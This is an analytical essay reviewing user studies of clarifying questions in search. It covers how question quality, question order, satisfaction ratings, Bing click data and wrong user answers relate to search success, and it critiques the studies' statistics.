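*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a large study of people searching with clarifying questions of high, middling or low quality. The researchers measured how well people found relevant information, how they searched and how satisfied they were. High-quality questions improved performance and satisfaction, but mid- and low-quality questions did harm. The researchers suggest that people may be better off with no clarifying questions than with mid- or low-quality ones.

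That study treated each question separately. *Asking Clarifying Questions*, a follow-up by Zou, Sun and colleagues, tested whether the order of good and bad questions matters. The 89 participants, recruited online, completed 241 search sessions on four tasks, such as gathering information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. They typed queries into an imitation of Bing and bookmarked the pages they found relevant. One group had a plain search page, while the other saw clarifying questions with up to five options. Clicking an option added its text to the query and ran a new search.

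These are the averages per session. A correct bookmark is one on a page that really was relevant to the task.

| Questions shown | Correct bookmarks | Session time | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 67 s | 3.33 | 25% |
| After every query, some of high quality | 2.47 | 109 s | 3.32 | 62% |
| High quality only | 2.96 | 90 s | 3.65 | 72% |
| Mid quality only | 1.58 | 56 s | 3.63 | 50% |
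| Low quality only | 2.17 | 69 s | 3.00 | 22% |

People who saw only high-quality questions found more relevant pages in less time than people who saw a question after every query, and they were more satisfied. Seeing a question after every query also slowed people down, to about 1.4 relevant pages per minute by the study's measure, compared with 1.7 without questions and 2.0 with only high-quality ones.

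The evidence for these differences is weak. The published averages are consistent with about 26 sessions that had only high-quality questions, so the figure of 2.96 correct bookmarks has a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than the difference between that figure and the one for always asking. None of the behavioural measures in these sessions differed significantly from those in sessions without questions.

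The order of the questions seemed to affect satisfaction more than the number of correct bookmarks. Sessions where a low-quality question came before a high-quality one had an average satisfaction of 3.04 and 2.64 correct bookmarks, compared with 3.33 and 2.82 where one high-quality question came before another. The effect on the next search looked larger. People spent 18 seconds on the results page and made 0.32 correct bookmarks when a high-quality question directly followed a low-quality one, compared with 31 seconds and 0.65 when it followed another high-quality one. The published tests don't compare these two cases with each other, but if the difference is real, scoring each question on its own would miss it.

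### Why quality and results agreed

The first of these studies is the clearest case so far of better questions leading to better results. The follow-up shows how such a link can come from the way researchers choose and label the questions.

In the follow-up, a high-quality question had to be fluent, clarify the user's intent correctly and be "highly helpful for completing the search task". The last criterion required labelers to predict the outcome, so if they predicted at all well, their labels were bound to agree with the results to some extent.

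The labellers also knew what the searcher wanted. For the Bellevue task, a high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among its options. A low-quality one was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" The second question might be better for somebody looking for the hospital, but it was low-quality here because none of its options led to the right city. A rater or search engine with only the query "Bellevue" could not have known that.

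Finally, Zou and colleagues deliberately made the differences in quality large. Two experts wrote questions for each of the three levels, 23 people in a pilot study labelled them again, and the researchers removed every question on which the experts and the pilot users disagreed. This is the reverse of range restriction. By the formula used for the Amazon study, a correlation of 0.1 among ordinary questions would rise to 0.29 if the researchers tripled the spread of quality. The agreement in their results is useful to a developer who wants to remove off-topic questions. It is much weaker evidence on whether ratings can help a developer choose between two sensible questions, such as one about the file format and one about the client.

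### Satisfaction as an outcome

In the follow-up study, satisfaction didn't track how much people found, though it seems attractive as an outcome score because it comes from the user and applies to any task. Across the four groups of sessions with no questions or with only low-, mid- or high-quality questions, the rank correlation between average satisfaction and correct bookmarks was 0.2. People who saw only mid-quality questions were almost as satisfied as those who saw only high-quality ones, yet they found the fewest relevant pages. People who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied but found slightly more relevant pages than people who saw no questions.

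Four averages from small groups can't establish that satisfaction and results are unrelated, but the pattern is plausible because people rarely know which relevant pages they have missed. Mid-quality sessions were the shortest, so people may also have been pleased to finish quickly. Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of results when an assistant writes the answer, as in the *Is That Clear?* experiment.

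Although satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the result, developers still have good reason to measure it, because users who find a system's questions annoying may stop using the system even if the questions help.

### Human labels and clicks

Search engines can collect another kind of evidence from millions of people by counting clicks. The 1,034 search panes that Tavakoli and Zamani gave to LLM judges come from a dataset that also records how often Bing's users clicked on each pane. Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues used the dataset in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* to test whether human labels could predict the clicks.

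The dataset has at least three panes for each of the 306 queries. Crowd workers marked the panes for quality, preference, coverage, and the diversity and order of the options. The researchers ranked each query's panes by each of these marks separately and counted how often the top-ranked pane also had the most clicks. They also calculated nDCG@1, which is 1 if the top-ranked pane is the most-clicked one and gives partial credit for a less popular pane.

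| Panes ranked by | Most-clicked pane came first | nDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.9% | 0.448 |
| Overall quality | 56.2% | 0.433 |
| Preference | 55.9% | 0.459 |
| Diversity | 52.3% | 0.454 |
| Order of the options | 48.4% | 0.412 |
| SVM-rank, a model that combines labels | 42.7% | 0.456 |
| Random order | 30.7% | 0.403 |

The first column suggests that human labels are quite good at finding the most-clicked pane, and Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that labels and clicks correspond for this purpose. When they used the labels to rank all the panes, they found no significant improvement over a random order.

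The two columns are inconsistent. A ranking that puts the most-clicked pane first gets an nDCG@1 of 1 for that query, so the average nDCG@1 can't be lower than the share in the first column. It is higher for the random order and SVM-rank, but lower for all five human labels. Ties are a likely explanation. With marks out of five, several panes for the same query will often tie for the top mark. If the researchers counted a success whenever the most-clicked pane was among them, the labels had an advantage over a random order, which has no ties. SVM-rank's scores would rarely tie, so its 12-point lead over chance may be a better guide to how much the labels can predict.

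Earlier results from the same dataset were much less favourable. *MIMICS-Duo* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2022) broke ties at random and reported that the pane with the highest quality label was also the most clicked for 36.3% of queries, compared with 33.2% for a random order. The correlation between quality and clicks was −0.032 in that paper and 0.304 in the later one. Even the higher figure would account for only 9% of the variation in clicks. Until such a large difference on the same data is explained, neither paper is strong evidence about how well labels predict clicks.

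### What a click measures

Clicks depend on what else is on the page, so they don't measure the same thing as quality ratings. For the query "why is my printer offline", one clarifying pane asked about the version of Windows and another about the brand of printer. Workers rated the Windows pane 5 out of 5 for quality and the brand pane 3. Bing's users hardly ever clicked on the Windows pane, while the brand pane reached level 8 on an engagement scale from 0 to 10. The search results shown to the workers were all about versions of Windows. Tavakoli and colleagues suggest that people click on a pane when it covers something the results leave out.

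Clicks on clarifying questions may contain information that ratings lack. The search results are what the user would get without answering, so someone who clicks may have decided that those results aren't good enough. This would be close to judging whether the question was necessary, which a rater can't easily do from its wording.

A click isn't task success either, because it happens before the user sees the new results. In the study of question order, people clicked on 26% of the low-quality questions, 66% of the mid-quality ones and 63% of the high-quality ones. The click rate was much lower for off-topic questions but didn't separate the top two levels, even though people who saw only mid-quality questions found far fewer relevant pages. Zou and colleagues then trained a model to decide when to show a question, using clicks as the correct answers. It predicted clicks with 75.5% accuracy,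 compared with about 50% for always showing or always hiding the question, but it wasn't trained to predict whether a question would help the user.

### Clicks and dissatisfaction on Bing

Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied the clicks themselves on a much larger scale. In their data, Bing showed a clarification pane 74.6 million times, for about 5.5 million different queries.

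The click rate varied greatly with the wording of the question. General questions such as "What would you like to know about ...?" were the most common and had relatively low click rates. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" had much higher rates. The rates for "Which ... do you mean?" and "What are you trying to do?" differed by as much as 500%. Each wording appeared with different queries, so rewording a question might not have the same effect. For example, people who see "Who are you shopping for?" are probably looking for a present and may welcome suggestions.

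People clicked on clarifying questions about twice as often when a query had one meaning with several aspects as when it had several meanings. Zamani and colleagues think this is because one meaning of an ambiguous query often dominates, and the top search results already cover it. An ambiguous query therefore may not need a clarifying question, as decision theory predicts when the system's best guess is nearly always right.

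To get closer to the task outcome, the researchers measured dissatisfaction. They counted a user as dissatisfied in a session if the user left a search result after a short time or soon typed a similar query. Sessions in which people used the pane had 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing as a whole. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing shows no pane for many queries, including any search for a particular website.

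Users also choose whether to click, so those who use the pane may differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of all searches are easy, with 15% dissatisfaction, and half are hard, with 25%, for an overall rate of 20%. If 83% of the people who use the pane have easy searches, their rate will be 16.7%, about 16.6% lower than the average, even if the pane does nothing. But people may instead turn to the pane when the results are poor, in which case the pane would help more than the figure suggests.

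To remove both kinds of selection, researchers could show the pane to a random half of users and compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they clicked. But Zamani and colleagues point out that clicking an option itself starts a new search. A measure that treats new searches as a sign of failure might therefore penalize the pane for working as intended. Counting how many people eventually found what they needed would avoid this problem, but search logs rarely show whether they did.

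### Predicting labels and calling it satisfaction

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines a useful question as one that leads to higher user satisfaction, then tries to predict usefulness from features such as the question's length and emotional tone. However, it measures satisfaction by the quality label that annotators gave the pane, and the searchers never reported how satisfied they were.

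Annotators and searchers preferred different wordings. Across the paper's two sets of labels, "What would you like to know about ...?" ranked near the top, above both "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?". On Bing, the last two had far higher click rates than the first. The paper's explanation for its ranking is that people value questions that ask for detail and lose patience with requests to rephrase what they want. That may be true of annotators, but it is hard to reconcile with the click rates.

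Neither ranking shows which question gave people better results. But a model that learns to predict the annotators' labels will recommend general questions that Bing's users mostly ignored. The paper's best classifier predicted those labels with a precision of 0.97.

### Wrong answers and fatigue

Even a well-chosen question is useful only if people answer it correctly. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured how often people do so in an online experiment with paid crowd workers. Each worker chose a category on Amazon and read the description of a product from it. The description then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking questions such as "Is [cotton] relevant to the product you are looking for?", which the worker could answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system chose each question by information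 gain and showed the 16 most likely products after each answer.

For one group, the system recorded people's answers but searched using the correct answers from the product description. This closely resembles a simulation in which the user has the complete request. For the other group, the system used the answers people gave.

| | Correct answers used | People's answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
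| Answers that contradicted the description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Average questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Using people's own answers nearly doubled the number of questions and halved the share of people who said they stopped because they had found the product. A simulation with perfect answers would have produced only the better results and missed the people who gave up.

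The formula for information gain shows why errors are so expensive. A yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half is worth 1 bit if the answer is always right. If a fraction e of the answers is wrong, it is worth

IG = 1 − H(e)

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. In the second group, 13.5% of the "yes" and "no" answers were wrong, which reduces the value to 0.43 bits. Counting "not sure" as no information brings it down to 0.39. Even a system that allowed for errors perfectly would need about two and a half times as many questions to learn as much as it would from a perfect simulated user.

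These error rates may not apply to people with needs of their own. The workers had to remember a description of something they hadn't chosen, while somebody who wants a particular coat is unlikely to forget its colour. But real shoppers often haven't decided what they want, and then no answer is reliably correct. The questions were also odd, since a worker might reasonably say that cotton is relevant to a shirt even if the description doesn't mention it.

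Users made errors far more often on some questions than on others, and they almost always answered a few questions wrong. A simulated user that makes mistakes at random would therefore be only a small improvement on one that makes none. The simulated user should make more mistakes on questions that people find confusing, so that systems are rewarded for asking questions people can answer. Researchers could estimate the error rates by asking real users a sample of each system's questions.

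The experiment also gives some idea of how much of a burden questions place on users. People took six or seven seconds on average to answer a question, so 21 questions took a little over two minutes. In the group with perfect answers, about half said they were willing to answer six to ten questions. A fixed penalty per question therefore probably overstates the burden of the first few questions and understates that of later ones. The workers were paid to take part, so ordinary users might well stop sooner.

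For an assistant that acts on the reply, a wrong answer can do more harm than a slower search. In the report example, an error rate of 10% was enough to make the question about the client worthless. People probably make fewer mistakes about who should get their own report than about a stranger's shopping. But the margin is small, so a developer would need to measure the error rate before relying on the answers.
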